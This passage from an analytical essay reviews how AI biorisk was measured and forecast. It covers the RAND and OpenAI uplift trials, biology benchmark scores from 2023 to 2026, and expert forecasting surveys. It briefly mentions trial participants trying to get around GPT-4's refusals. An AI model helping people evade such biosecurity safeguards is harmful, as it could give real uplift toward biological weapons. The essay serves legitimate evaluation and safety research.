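Mouton and colleagues wrote that their sample could have detected a change of about 1.0 point. An *observed* difference of about that size would have been statistically significant. But if the true gain were exactly 1.0, the observed gain would fall below that mark by chance about half the time, and the trial would miss the effect. Researchers usually want at least an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect (80 percent *power*). For this trial, that requires a true gain of about 1.4 points, or 40 percent of the control teams' average.

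On the other hand, if a model had turned the typical plan into a satisfactory one, it would have raised the plan's score by about 3.5 points, and RAND would almost certainly have noticed. The trial is therefore fairly good evidence that these two models, with their refusals in place, did not greatly improve the plans such teams could make, but it is poor evidence that they gave no help. In its published summary, RAND claimed only that the models "did not measurably change the risk." The accompanying press release went further. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, quoted its statement that models "do not increase the risk" of an attack by a non-state actor and called this a possible overstatement, because the trial had covered only planning.

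Mouton and colleagues estimated that detecting a difference of 0.22 points with this design would take ten times the sample, which means 120 teams, or 360 people working up to 80 hours each. They suggested reducing the variation between plans instead, for example by giving every team the same background information at the start so that prior knowledge would affect the plans less.

### OpenAI's trial with GPT-4

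OpenAI published a larger trial the same month in *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024). OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. In each cohort, 25 randomly chosen participants could use GPT-4 and the internet. The other 25 could use the internet but no AI tools, including AI summaries in search results.

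OpenAI divided the making of a biological threat into five stages, and Gryphon wrote one task for each. Each task concerned a different agent, so that nobody would learn a complete process. Participants worked alone under supervision for up to five hours, and typically finished in about three. A Gryphon specialist graded their answers from 1 to 10 without knowing who had used the model. A second specialist and an automated grader checked the grades.

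*Accuracy* measured whether an answer included the key steps. *Completeness* measured whether it included the details needed to carry them out, which OpenAI called "tacit information." Anything a participant could write down is not tacit in Collins's sense, so a high completeness score would not have answered the skeptics' objection. The graders also scored how innovative the answers were, and OpenAI recorded how long each task took and how hard the participants found it.

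Experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy and 0.82 points higher for completeness than experts without it. The students' gains were 0.25 and 0.41 points. OpenAI described this as "at most a mild uplift" and reported that none of the differences was statistically significant. It suspected that completeness rose partly because models write long answers, while people who search the web don't always record everything they find.

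OpenAI found no evidence that GPT-4 saved time or made the tasks feel easier, which counts against Gopal and colleagues' argument about convenience. People with the model visited fewer web pages, so they were using it to replace some of their searching. Because OpenAI assigned the tasks and paid people to do them, the trial couldn't show whether a model makes someone more likely to start such a project.

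The experts' larger gain is hard to interpret because the two cohorts used different models. OpenAI gave the experts a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly. The students used the ordinary version, and some of them spent a lot of time trying to get around its refusals. About 10 percent of the students' conversations contained a refusal or a technical error, compared with about 1 percent of the experts'. The experts may have gained more because they knew what to ask or because their model answered directly. OpenAI made this choice for security reasons, but as a result the students, who were the closest participants to the novices in its later definition of High capability, tested a product with safeguards rather than the model's underlying ability. OpenAI also noted that the students were more educated and experienced than it had expected, with a median age of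 25, so even they were not typical novices.

The scoring rule may also have made an effect harder to detect. Participants who missed an early step got no credit for later steps in the same part of the task, even if those were right. OpenAI reasoned that someone who fails at a basic step can't succeed at an advanced one. Walsh pointed out that a person who made one early mistake could get nearly the same score as a person who knew nothing.

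### Was OpenAI's bar for significance too strict?

OpenAI used a stricter standard of statistical significance than usual. Researchers conventionally call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 5 percent of the time. But if they run ten independent tests of something that has no effect, they have about a 40 percent chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95¹⁰). To guard against this, OpenAI applied the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the 5 percent by the number of tests. For accuracy alone, five tasks and two cohorts make ten tests, so the threshold is 0.5 percent. For all five measures, there are 50 tests, so the threshold is 0.1 percent.

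Correcting for multiple tests makes real effects harder to detect. With 25 people in each group and a test that looks only for improvement, as OpenAI's did, a trial has an 80 percent chance of detecting a true gain of about 0.7 standard deviations. After a correction for ten tests, the gain must be about 1.0 standard deviation for the same chance of detection, enough for the average person with the model to outscore roughly 84 percent of the people without it. OpenAI acknowledged that its trial could detect only very large effects.

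Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, argued that OpenAI should not have used the correction. He wrote that it makes sense for researchers who search through many unrelated comparisons with no particular hypothesis. In his view, OpenAI had one obvious hypothesis, that a model makes people more accurate, and could have tested it once on everyone's total score. OpenAI conceded in a footnote that the difference would have been statistically significant if it had looked only at total accuracy and made no correction. Marcus didn't think the company had meant to hide anything, but he would have sent the paper back for revision.

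OpenAI's own reasoning supports him. In the same publication, it warned that the usual methods are meant to prevent false alarms, but that in a test for danger a missed effect can do far more harm than a false alarm. By that reasoning, OpenAI should not have rested its main conclusion on a correction that makes missed effects more likely.

The case for the correction is that OpenAI also compared the groups on each task, and with so many comparisons a few would probably look impressive by luck. Marcus, for example, cited a task on which four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 scored at least 8 out of 10, compared with one of the 25 without it, and suggested that the model might have made success four times as likely. But if those five experts would have done well anyway, a random split would put at least four of them in the GPT-4 group about 17 percent of the time. Marcus also picked this task out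 of five after seeing the results, which the correction is meant to discourage.

He also noted that the experts with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks, and compared this to five coin flips all coming up tails, which has a 1 in 32 chance of happening. The comparison overstates the evidence because the same people did all five tasks. A group that happened to include a few better researchers would tend to lead on every one.

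Marcus is right about the main result. Total accuracy was the natural thing to test, and on that measure the trial gives some evidence that GPT-4 without refusals helped experts a little. This evidence from 50 people is suggestive, and the trial needs repeating, as Marcus said. The correction was appropriate for claims about particular tasks, about which the trial established almost nothing.

### What the studies implied about later models

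None of the four studies gave an older and a newer model to similar people under the same conditions, which researchers would have needed to do to see a trend. RAND's two models were both available in the same summer. The MIT students had both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 but didn't compare them systematically. Casagrande's tests of simulated earlier versions remained the best evidence of a trend, but they measured answers to questions rather than what people could do with the answers.

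Most of the researchers still made some prediction. Soice and colleagues expected a suitable pathogen to become widely accessible as soon as scientists identified it, so their forecast depended on progress in virology at least as much as on progress in AI. Gopal and colleagues wrote that current models had arguably not reached the point where releasing them openly did more harm than good, but added, "Future models will." They based this on the past pace of improvement and gave no date.

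Mouton and colleagues at RAND did not measure how far attack planning lay beyond the models' abilities. They wrote that it might be just out of reach for current models, or so complex that it would always stay out of reach. They hadn't tested any model without safeguards, and they warned that later models might be both more capable and less restricted. OpenAI wrote that it "seems possible" that future systems could give malicious users sizable help. Marcus wrote that nothing in the GPT-4 result showed that GPT-5 would be safe.

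Nothing in the trials contradicted Amodei's forecast. Experts gained less than a point, which fits his claim that the models of 2023 filled in only some of the missing steps. The result fits the skeptics' view equally well, and OpenAI's team accepted part of their argument. The team had found step-by-step methods and troubleshooting advice online more easily than it expected, yet biological attacks have been rare. It concluded that a lack of laboratory access and relevant expertise was more likely to stop people than a lack of information.

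OpenAI hoped to repeat its trial on later models as a "tripwire," to warn it early if a model began to give dangerous help. But it admitted that it didn't know how large an uplift would be dangerous. It had treated a score of 8 out of 10 as concerning, but had no evidence linking that score to what a person could do in a laboratory. A trial with more participants would measure the uplift more precisely, but wouldn't show how much was dangerous. Anthropic had the same problem in 2025, when it ran its own trials with written plans.

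Some researchers began to look at laboratory work instead. Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues (2024) reported in *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks* that a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory had been assessing since July 2024 how well GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, could help people with standard laboratory tasks, such as keeping cells alive in culture. A randomized trial with novices doing laboratory work came later.

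## How fast did models improve on biology tests between 2023 and early 2025?

The best models went from scoring below human experts on most published biology tests in early 2023 to scoring well above them by the spring of 2025. Testers can track this trend because a written test takes little time to run, so they can give the same questions to every new model. None of the early uplift trials could show a trend.

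### Why testers chose these abilities

Many proxy tests measure *precursor properties*, abilities that must come before the dangerous one according to a theory of the threat. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) sets out such a theory, in which an attacker chooses what to make, repeatedly designs, builds, tests and learns from the results, and then releases the biological agent.

The choosing stage requires factual knowledge. The designing stage requires skill with sequences, the strings of letters that represent DNA and proteins. The building stage requires an understanding of protocols, the step-by-step instructions for laboratory work, and the ability to troubleshoot if the first attempt fails.

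A low score on these four abilities can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but a high score isn't enough to show that it has, because the model might still be unable to combine the abilities into a workable project. Li and colleagues made the same point about their test.

They also answered the objection that materials and equipment are the real obstacle, arguing that automated and outsourced laboratories may make equipment easier to get and that some knowledge helps people get past physical obstacles. Both points are reasonable, but a forecaster can't use them to judge how much a given score matters.

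### Three tests, from facts to troubleshooting

WMDP, short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, mostly measures factual knowledge. Its biology section has between 1,273 and 1,520 four-choice questions, depending on the version. Specialists wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organizations checked each one. The researchers withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish. Two models scored about as well on these as on the published questions, which suggests that the public test is a fair proxy for more hazardous knowledge. The test does not measure whether anyone could use that knowledge.

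In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, written for the research organization Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) reviewed developers' tests and thought many of WMDP's questions read like a science quiz. Li and colleagues may have written them this way because they built WMDP partly to help researchers remove dangerous knowledge from models.

LAB-Bench, from the research organization FutureHouse, tests models on the everyday work of a biologist. It has separate sections on working with sequences, planning DNA cloning, reading scientific figures and finding mistakes in protocols. The US AI Safety Institute used it to test OpenAI's o1 (joint report by US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). For the protocol section, the test's designers put errors into published protocols. Ho and Berg doubted that these errors resemble the ones people make at the bench,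 and noted that a real attacker could look up the correct version.

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) comes closest to measuring the practical knowledge that Collins's physicists lacked. Jasper Götting and colleagues published it in April 2025. Its 322 questions, many with images, cover practical problems in virology, such as growing cells or isolating a virus. SecureBio, the biosecurity organization behind the test, left out general molecular biology and openly hazardous material. Experts tried to write questions that people can't answer by searching the web, and other experts reviewed them.

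To get a VCT question right, a model has to pick every correct statement in a list and no incorrect ones. Random guessing would succeed about once in 32 tries on a list of five statements, but it gets a quarter of WMDP questions right. A score of 40 percent is therefore far more impressive on the VCT than on WMDP.

Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1 percent on questions in their own specialties. The score is low partly because an expert who judges four statements correctly and one incorrectly gets no credit for the question. The questions also draw on experience that even a specialist may not have had.

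### The scores, model by model

Models did well on factual knowledge first. GPT-4, released in March 2023, got 81.6 percent of WMDP's biology questions right when Li and colleagues tested it. If it knew some answers and guessed the rest, it knew about 75 percent of them (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.755 = 0.816). Two smaller models that anyone could download, Yi-34B and Zephyr-7B, scored 76.3 and 65.5 percent. Both came out after GPT-4, so plotting all three scores by release date would make it look as if models were getting worse at biology. Analysts usually avoid this by plotting the best score so far.

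*LLMs Outperform Experts on Challenging Biology Benchmarks* (Lennart Justen, May 2025) has the longest series of results across model generations. Justen's tests included the biology sections of WMDP and of two general exams, questions about published research, and the cloning and protocol sections of LAB-Bench. Ho and Berg combined his results with scores from developers and other researchers. On most of the tests, models started below the human experts in early 2023, overtook them, and then approached a perfect score.

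Most of those tests are multiple choice, so a model only has to recognize the right answer, which is easier than producing it. The UK AI Safety Institute, a government body since renamed the AI Security Institute, instead required written answers in the tests it reported in May 2024. Its *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI* describes testing five publicly available models, which it did not name, on more than 600 private questions in chemistry and biology.

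Some questions were written as a novice might ask them, with misconceptions that a good answer had to correct. Others were written as a specialist in a narrow field might ask them. For comparison, people with doctorates or relevant work experience also answered questions, with web search and up to an hour for each. Most of the models did about as well as these experts. One gave incomplete answers more often, and another was slightly weaker overall. One model did better than the experts at suggesting experimental approaches in advanced biology. Some models used functions that don't exist when they wrote code for laboratory robots.

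Another language model graded the answers. On a sample that people had also graded, it marked a wrong answer correct less than 1 percent of the time. It was worse at recognizing partly correct answers. Its agreement with human graders was 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, compared with 0.8 between the humans. The finding that models often gave fully correct answers is therefore more reliable than any ranking of the five models based on small differences in score.

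UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracks results on this kind of test for models released between 2022 and October 2025. Its Biology QA test has more than 280 open-ended questions, on which experts scored 38 percent. Models from 2022 scored 40 percent below that baseline, or about 23 percent. A model first beat the baseline at the beginning of 2024, and in 2025 the leading score was 60 percent above it, or about 61 percent.

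UK AISI also had models write complete protocols, which it graded from 1 to 10, with scores below 5 for those that lacked something essential. Models first wrote feasible protocols in late 2024, and the institute confirmed in a laboratory that some of them could work. Models also got better at troubleshooting at about the same time. By March 2025, Anthropic had reported that Claude went from below the expert baseline on the VCT to comfortably above it within a year. *Biological weapons development*, from the tracker TakeOverBench, lists OpenAI's o3, released that April, at 44 percent, about twice the experts' average.

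| Test | Model | Date | Score | Comparison | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, biology | GPT-4 | released March 2023 | 81.6% | guessing: 25% | Li and colleagues |
| UK Biology QA | leading models | 2022 | about 23% | experts: 38% | UK AISI |
| UK Biology QA | leading model | early 2024 | just above 38% | experts: 38% | UK AISI |
| UK Biology QA | leading model | 2025 | about 61% | experts: 38% | UK AISI |
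| VCT | o3 | April 2025 | 44% | experts: 22.1% | TakeOverBench |
| VCT | Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 48% | experts: 22.1% | TakeOverBench |
| VCT | GPT-5.5, before release | April 2026 | 52.0% | experts: 22.1% | SecureBio |

Models acquired these abilities in roughly the order the theory suggests: facts by 2023, expert-level written answers by early 2024, workable protocols by the end of 2024, and troubleshooting by spring 2025. Sequence work is the exception. UK AISI found that models could fetch DNA sequences from online databases but still struggled to design a plasmid, a small circle of DNA, from start to finish, and sometimes joined the pieces in the wrong order.

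### Projecting the scores forward from 2024

UK AISI's Biology QA is the best series for testing whether someone in mid-2024 could have predicted the 2025 scores. AISI published the numbers only later, so the forecast is a reconstruction.

A straight line fitted to percentage scores eventually passes 100, so forecasters can instead convert each score *p* to *log-odds*, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which have no upper limit. On this scale, going from 50 to 73 percent is as large a step as going from 73 to 88, or from 88 to 95. Using it assumes that each of these steps is about equally hard for a model.

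1. The scores known by mid-2024 are 23 percent for 2022 and 38 percent for early 2024. In log-odds they are −1.22 and −0.49, a gain of 0.73.
2. UK AISI gives no month for the 2022 score. If it belongs to the middle of that year, the gain took about 18 months.
3. Another 18 months at the same pace leads to mid-2025 and a log-odds of −0.49 + 0.73 = 0.24.
4. Converted back to a percentage, that is 56 percent.

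The leading model scored about 61 percent in 2025, so the projection was good, though slightly low. A straight line through the raw percentages would have given 53 percent. The choice of scale matters little here because all the scores are near the middle of the range. It would matter much more on WMDP, where GPT-4 started at 82 percent.

The choice of date matters more. If the 2022 score is from December, the same gain took only 12 months, and the projection for mid-2025 rises to 65 percent. If it is from January, the gain took two years, and the projection falls to 51 percent. A forecaster with only these two scores could have defended any projection in that range. The uncertainty looks worse in a forecast of when models would reach 61 percent. Dating the 2022 score to the middle of the year gives a forecast near the end of 2025, while dating it to December gives about April 2025.

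In late 2024 developers also began to release reasoning models. OpenAI's o1 was the first prominent one, and o3 was its successor. Trend lines fitted in mid-2024 could not have included results from these models.

The VCT gives a rough idea of their effect. Suppose the best model of March 2024 matched the experts' score of 22.1 percent, which is a guess based on Anthropic's report that Claude was still below them at about that time. At the pace of Biology QA, the best score in April 2025 would have been between 32 and 38 percent, depending on whether we use the mid-2022 or the December date. But o3 scored 44 percent. To reach that, the best score would have had to rise by about 0.94 log-odds a year, faster than either version of the Biology QA trend.

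A forecaster who expected this faster pace to continue for another year would have overestimated progress, predicting a score of 67 percent by April 2026. The best score that SecureBio had recorded by then was 52.0 percent, so growth had slowed to about a third of that faster pace. The jump looks more like a one-time gain than a lasting acceleration.

This is at best weak evidence that reasoning sped up progress, because troubleshooting may have improved faster than the skills in Biology QA for other reasons. Biology QA shows no clear jump, since its 2025 score, from when reasoning models were available, is within the range the old trend predicted. To isolate the effect of reasoning, researchers would have to compare otherwise similar models with and without it on the same questions.

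### Why a trend in scores is hard to interpret

A test stops being useful once models get nearly everything right. Ho and Berg judged that WMDP and LAB-Bench had largely reached this point by June 2025, while the VCT had not. WMDP scores had little room to rise from the start, because when the test appeared in March 2024, a year-old model could already answer four-fifths of its biology questions. Researchers could use it to check whether a model had hazardous knowledge, but not to predict when models would acquire it. Errors in the answer key can also keep scores below 100 percent. If 5 percent of the official answers are wrong, a model that knows everything will score 95 percent and appear to have stalled.

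Better elicitation can raise scores even if the model stays the same. UK AISI found that in late 2024 the best added tools and structure raised the success rate in software engineering by almost 40 percent over the best basic setup. It didn't publish a similar figure for biology, but its sequence-retrieval task depends on giving the model web search and biology software. A trend line that joins a plain model from 2023 to a well-equipped one from 2025 therefore mixes improvements in models with improvements in testing. That mixture may be right for predicting danger, since an attacker could use the better tools too, but it is misleading for predicting how good the next model will be.

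Refusals distort scores in the other direction, by lowering them. SecureBio found that Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90 percent of the questions on one of its newer tests but did very well on those it answered. If a model refuses 90 questions out of 100 and gets eight of the other ten right, it scores 8 percent when refusals count as wrong and 80 percent when testers leave them out. The second figure is closer to what an attacker could get from a model with its refusals removed, but only if the questions it refused were no harder than the rest.

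Answers can also leak into models' training data. Li and colleagues warned that many of their biology questions came from freely available papers that the models had probably read. A model might do well by remembering a paper without understanding it. Private questions, like UK AISI's, reduce this problem. So do questions about practical experience that nobody has written down, which is one reason Ho and Berg considered the VCT much more informative than the other two tests.

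The human baseline causes the most confusion, because passing it has no fixed relation to reaching a danger level. Virologists who score 22 percent on the VCT still run successful experiments, because at work they can ask a colleague, repeat a step, or notice that a culture looks wrong. The baseline also depends on whom the testers recruit. UK AISI's experts included people it considered equivalent to doctorate holders, such as those with at least four years in biosecurity policy, who may have spent little time in a lab. An average of individual scores is also easier to beat than a team of leading virologists.

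More importantly, the companies' thresholds concern novices, and none of these tests includes one. UK AISI cautioned in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that knowledge alone is "far from sufficient" to match the laboratory support that a researcher with a doctorate can give.

Ho and Berg concluded that the tests did not provide strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons. They still thought Anthropic had been largely justified in activating the ASL-3 safeguards, because the tests could no longer rule the possibility out. The best reason for confidence that models were safe had been that they didn't know enough. Rising scores had removed that reason by 2025, but the scores were not a good measure of how dangerous the models had become.

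### Where the scores stood in 2026

In April 2026, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0 percent on the VCT, higher than every expert who had taken the test. Only one earlier model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, had done that. GPT-5.5 also outscored all the experts on two other tests, with 56.2 percent on a newer test of basic molecular biology techniques and 64.7 percent on one on practical work with pathogens of particular concern.

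SecureBio has since moved on to a harder test, World Class Biology, which has 96 questions about knowledge that it believes only a handful of specialists have. Models must write out their answers. GPT-5.5 scored 53.2 percent, while the older GPT-5.2 Pro scored 63.2 percent on the questions it didn't refuse. Only one human matched GPT-5.5, and that person answered only two questions.

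## When did outside forecasters expect the thresholds to be reached?

In the winter of 2024–25, two organizations asked people outside the AI companies for forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, asked specialists in biology and biosecurity when models would reach certain abilities and how much danger these would add. Most expected the abilities in the 2030s, but a model reached one of them within months. AI Digest, a website that explains AI to general readers, asked whether OpenAI would rate a model High for weapons risk before the end of 2025. The typical respondent gave this a 30 percent chance, and the organizers later resolved the question as Yes.

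### The experts' dates

*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 46 experts and 22 superforecasters. FRI invited the superforecasters because they had done well in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. According to TIME, FRI questioned both groups between December 2024 and February 2025. The study's thirteen authors include Emily Soice, who had led the classroom exercise at MIT, and Seth Donoughe of SecureBio, which developed the VCT.

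FRI recruited the experts from top-ranked molecular biology laboratories, a consortium of biological engineers, think tanks, and workshops on AI and biosecurity. The institute's summary, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, reports that 27 of the 46 claimed expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and that 78 percent had a doctorate. They were well placed to judge what a virologist needs to know, but FRI had mostly not chosen them for their ability to judge how fast AI will improve.

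FRI asked respondents about thirteen abilities that models might develop, including outperforming the best of five teams of virologists on the VCT and doing well on long written questions about creating biological threats. It also asked about models that would enable 10 or 50 percent of non-experts to make live influenza virus, which depends on laboratory work and is much harder to achieve than a good score on a written test. Most experts expected models to gain these abilities between 2030 and 2040. The median respondent did not expect a model to match the top team on the VCT until after 2030.

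### Five teams of virologists

SecureBio was already testing models on the VCT while FRI was collecting its forecasts, though the respondents didn't know this. In March 2025, after the survey had closed, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy recommended $37,000 for a study of how groups of experts do on the test. Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements* (2025) explains that comparing a model with experts who work together gives better context for its abilities than comparing it with virologists working alone. This grant apparently funded the team comparison.

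The earlier comparison was with individual virologists. According to *AIs are expert-level at many virology skills*, OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8 percent overall and beat 94 percent of the virologists when SecureBio compared them on the same questions. But members of a team can pool their knowledge and catch each other's mistakes.

SecureBio and FRI found that o3 matched the top scorer among five teams. That is a higher bar than the average team's score. If five equally able teams differ only by luck, the best will on average score about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean. FRI's summary doesn't give the teams' sizes or scores, so it's hard to tell how close the result was.

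FRI's description of the mark also varies. Its forecasting chart refers to a model *outperforming* the top team, while the study's abstract refers to *matching* it. A tie would not count on the stricter reading, but Claude Opus 4.5 beat o3's score by four points in November 2025. The stricter reading therefore probably moves the date by months, which is small compared with the median forecast's error of more than five years. FRI thought that a model had probably reached the mark for long written questions too.

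The forecasters would have done better if they had known the existing scores. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* reports that models began to outscore individual virologists in February 2024, ten months before FRI began its survey. Suppose that the best model that month matched the experts' average of 22.1 percent, and that the top team's score was the same as o3's. Models would then have needed to gain about 1.01 in log-odds to match the team. At the rate models improved on UK AISI's Biology QA test, 0.49 to 0.73 a year, this would have taken 17 to 25 months, which gives a forecast between mid-2025 and early 2026. That forecast would still have been late, but by less than a year.

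Missing data is therefore a large part of the explanation, but probably not all of it. In an earlier FRI tournament on long-term risks, domain experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress on questions that had resolved by mid-2025, according to the institute's *Assessing near-term accuracy in the existential risk*. Those questions were about AI in general, and many of the relevant results were public.

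### From 0.3 to 1.5 percent a year

FRI also asked how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The experts' median estimate was 0.3 percent. It rose to 1.5 percent when they assumed that a model tested in the first quarter of 2026 had matched the top VCT team. It rose by similar amounts when they assumed any of several other abilities, and the superforecasters gave comparable answers.

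These judgements describe what the experts would believe if something happened. The experts had not observed any rise in risk, and nobody could check their numbers soon. The chance of ten years without such an epidemic is 97 percent if the annual risk is 0.3 percent and 86 percent if it is 1.5 percent, so a decade without one would only slightly favor the lower estimate.

The two figures do show how unlikely the experts thought the early date was. Take a single forecaster who holds both of them, and call the chance that a model reaches the mark by early 2026 *p* and the risk if none does *r*. To be consistent, the forecaster needs

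0.3 = 1.5*p* + *r*(1 − *p*).

*p* would be highest, at 20 percent, if the risk without such a model were zero. If that risk were a more realistic 0.25 percent, *p* would be 4 percent. This calculation is only an illustration, because the medians may come from different people, but it is consistent with a median date after 2030.

There are two problems with concluding that the risk became 1.5 percent when o3 matched the team, as TIME came close to doing under the headline "Today's AI Could Make Pandemics 5 Times More Likely, Experts Predict."

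First, some of the increase from 0.3 to 1.5 percent may reflect what forecasters inferred about the speed of AI progress, and not only the virology score itself. An expert who expected that score in 2032 and was told to assume it for 2026 would conclude that AI was advancing much faster than they had thought, and that by 2028 models might also be able to do other, more dangerous things.

The other difficulty is that an expert surprised to learn that o3 has matched the top team may decide either that an epidemic is now more likely or that the test is a worse guide to danger than it had seemed. FRI planned to question the same experts again to see whether their estimates rose as they had said they would. TIME cautioned that people find it especially hard to predict very rare events.

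If AI enabled half of all non-experts to make live influenza virus, the median expert put the annual risk at 1.25 percent, slightly below the figure for a high score on a written test. The difference may be noise, since each median comes from 46 people guessing at a small probability. Even so, one would expect the laboratory result to raise the estimate much more than the test score did, because novices who can make a live virus have overcome much of the practical difficulty that the skeptics emphasize. Either the experts took the test score as a sign that the laboratory ability would soon follow, or they couldn't distinguish so finely between small probabilities. I would put little weight on the exact factor of five.

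The experts thought safeguards would remove most of the added risk. In the scenario where half of non-experts could make the virus, they lowered their estimate from 1.25 to 0.4 percent if developers kept the weights of leading models private and protected them against jailbreaks, and if major economies required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. That would remove 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that the model had added. The lower estimate depends on these measures working as described, including against people trying to evade them.

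### The AI Digest survey

The respondents to AI Digest's survey knew more about AI than about biology. For *AI 2025 Forecasts*, Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) received usable answers from 421 people between November 30, 2024 and January 20, 2025. They advertised the survey on Twitter, through a mailing list and among their own contacts. All questions were optional.

Epoch AI's later analysis, written with the survey's organizers, describes the group as fairly junior. About 73 percent reported professional or academic experience in AI, and four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half of all respondents expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Three-quarters thought there was more than a 10 percent chance that such machines would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction. The group was therefore probably more inclined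 than most to expect dangerous models soon.

The survey asked whether OpenAI would report, by December 31, 2025, a model with a "pre-mitigation" rating of High or above for CBRN risk. Pre-mitigation means before the company adds safeguards. Respondents answered similar questions about the three other kinds of risk in OpenAI's 2023 framework:

| Risk | Rating at the time | Rating in question | Median forecast | Result |
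|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Medium | High | 30% | Yes |
| Cybersecurity | Low | Medium | 60% | Yes |
| Model autonomy | Low | Medium | 65% | Yes |
| Persuasion | Medium | High | 40% | None (OpenAI dropped the category) |

Published accounts disagree about the first entry. Binksmith and colleagues wrote that o1-preview, OpenAI's newest model when they designed the survey, was rated Low for CBRN and Medium for cybersecurity. Epoch AI correctly gives the opposite ratings. OpenAI's system card for the full o1, which reports its safety tests, gives the model's chemical and biological rating as "Medium (same as o1-preview)." The scorecard that The Decoder reproduced in *OpenAI classifies o1 AI models as medium risk for persuasion and bioweapons* also has CBRN at Medium and cybersecurity at Low. Binksmith and colleagues evidently swapped the two ratings in their summary, since they asked in the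 survey whether cybersecurity would rise to Medium, which would make no sense if it were already there.

The correction matters because High is one step above Medium but two above Low. OpenAI had only just moved from Low to Medium. *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*, a blog post from that autumn, notes that GPT-4o had been at Low and that the company moved to Medium because o1-preview helped trained experts plan significantly better than Google did. A respondent who extended that pattern might have expected another step within the year.

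### Why most respondents said no

Under the 2023 framework, a model could reach High either by enabling an expert to develop a new kind of threat or by giving someone with basic training, such as an introductory university biology course, enough extra help to create a CBRN threat. According to Epoch AI, many respondents argued that models would struggle to develop anything truly new, a reasonable view that addressed only the first route. Respondents also doubted that models would give non-experts meaningful help.

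Some forecasters may have expected OpenAI to avoid reporting a High rating even if a model deserved one. OpenAI had a commercial reason to do so, because its rules barred it from deploying any model rated above Medium after mitigation. A model that reached High would need safeguards good enough to bring its rating back down. Epoch AI thinks this worry played some part but can't explain the whole result, because it would have applied equally to cybersecurity and autonomy. I am less sure, because those ratings only had to rise from Low to Medium, which would not have stopped OpenAI from releasing a model.

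Respondents also had different information depending on when they answered, because OpenAI announced o3 in December, partway through the survey. Of the 413 people on the final leaderboard, 138 had forecast before the announcement and 275 after it, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Forecasts for several coding and mathematics tests rose after the news. The 30 percent figure combines answers from both periods.

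If people use probabilities well, three in ten of the events they give a 30 percent chance should happen, so a 30 percent forecast doesn't mean the forecaster was confident the event wouldn't happen. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who finished third overall, looked back on her answers and wrote in Planned Obsolescence that she thought she had done fine on the four risk questions.

### How a changed framework nearly voided the question

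In April 2025, OpenAI replaced the framework behind the survey's question with a second version, which no longer rated nuclear and radiological threats. In May, Binksmith and colleagues announced that they could not resolve the CBRN question and would mark it "ambiguous." They noted that OpenAI had already described its models as "on the cusp" of helping novices in a way that would cross the High threshold.

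The organizers nevertheless resolved it as Yes after the year ended. By then, OpenAI had applied the new High level to some of its models, and Epoch AI named GPT-5.2 as one that seemed to meet the old standard too. The decision is defensible because the new definition of High, which focuses on novices, is close to the old framework's wording about people with basic training. That wording covered *any* CBRN threat, so a biological threat alone would have been enough.

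The question asked whether OpenAI would report a model as *having* a score of High. The organizers counted OpenAI's 2025 activation as a Yes, although it was a precaution and OpenAI had not found that a model had crossed the threshold. I think they were right, because most people who answered No would have been surprised by the announcement, but a forecaster who read the question literally has some grounds for complaint.

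Forecasters on Metaculus, a website where people predict events and update their predictions as news arrives, considered the same question from December 4, 2024. In July 2025, Metaculus' *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st* (2024) showed a community forecast of 40 percent, with a range from 25 to 65 percent. By July 2026, more than six months after the question's closing date, the page, now titled *OpenAI flags high AI CBRN risk by 2025*, showed 10 percent. The drop is strange given what OpenAI had announced in the meantime. Forecasters may have doubted that the new ratings would count, but only nine people had forecast by July 2025, so one or two of them could have changed the number a lot.

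### Did the forecasters underestimate uplift?

FRI's respondents were wrong about when a model would match a team of virologists on a written test, and AI Digest's were too doubtful that a company would announce a rating. In neither survey were the forecasts compared with a measurement of what people could do with a model. The surveys are therefore not enough to support Epoch AI's conclusions that AI Digest's respondents underestimated how much models could help with biology, and that the experts and superforecasters in FRI's study drastically underestimated uplift.

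OpenAI's definition of High refers to help for novices, so the announcement is some evidence about uplift for anyone who trusts the company's judgement. But a forecast of the announcement depends on beliefs about both the models and OpenAI. Leaving aside false alarms, a respondent who saw a 50 percent chance that models would give novices serious help in 2025, and a 60 percent chance that OpenAI would say so if they did, would answer 30 percent. So would a respondent who saw only a 10 percent chance of serious help, was certain that OpenAI would report it, and expected the company to declare High as a precaution 22 percent of the time otherwise (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.22 ≈ 0.30). A Yes resolution makes both forecasts look equally low and doesn't show which respondent was closer to the truth about uplift.

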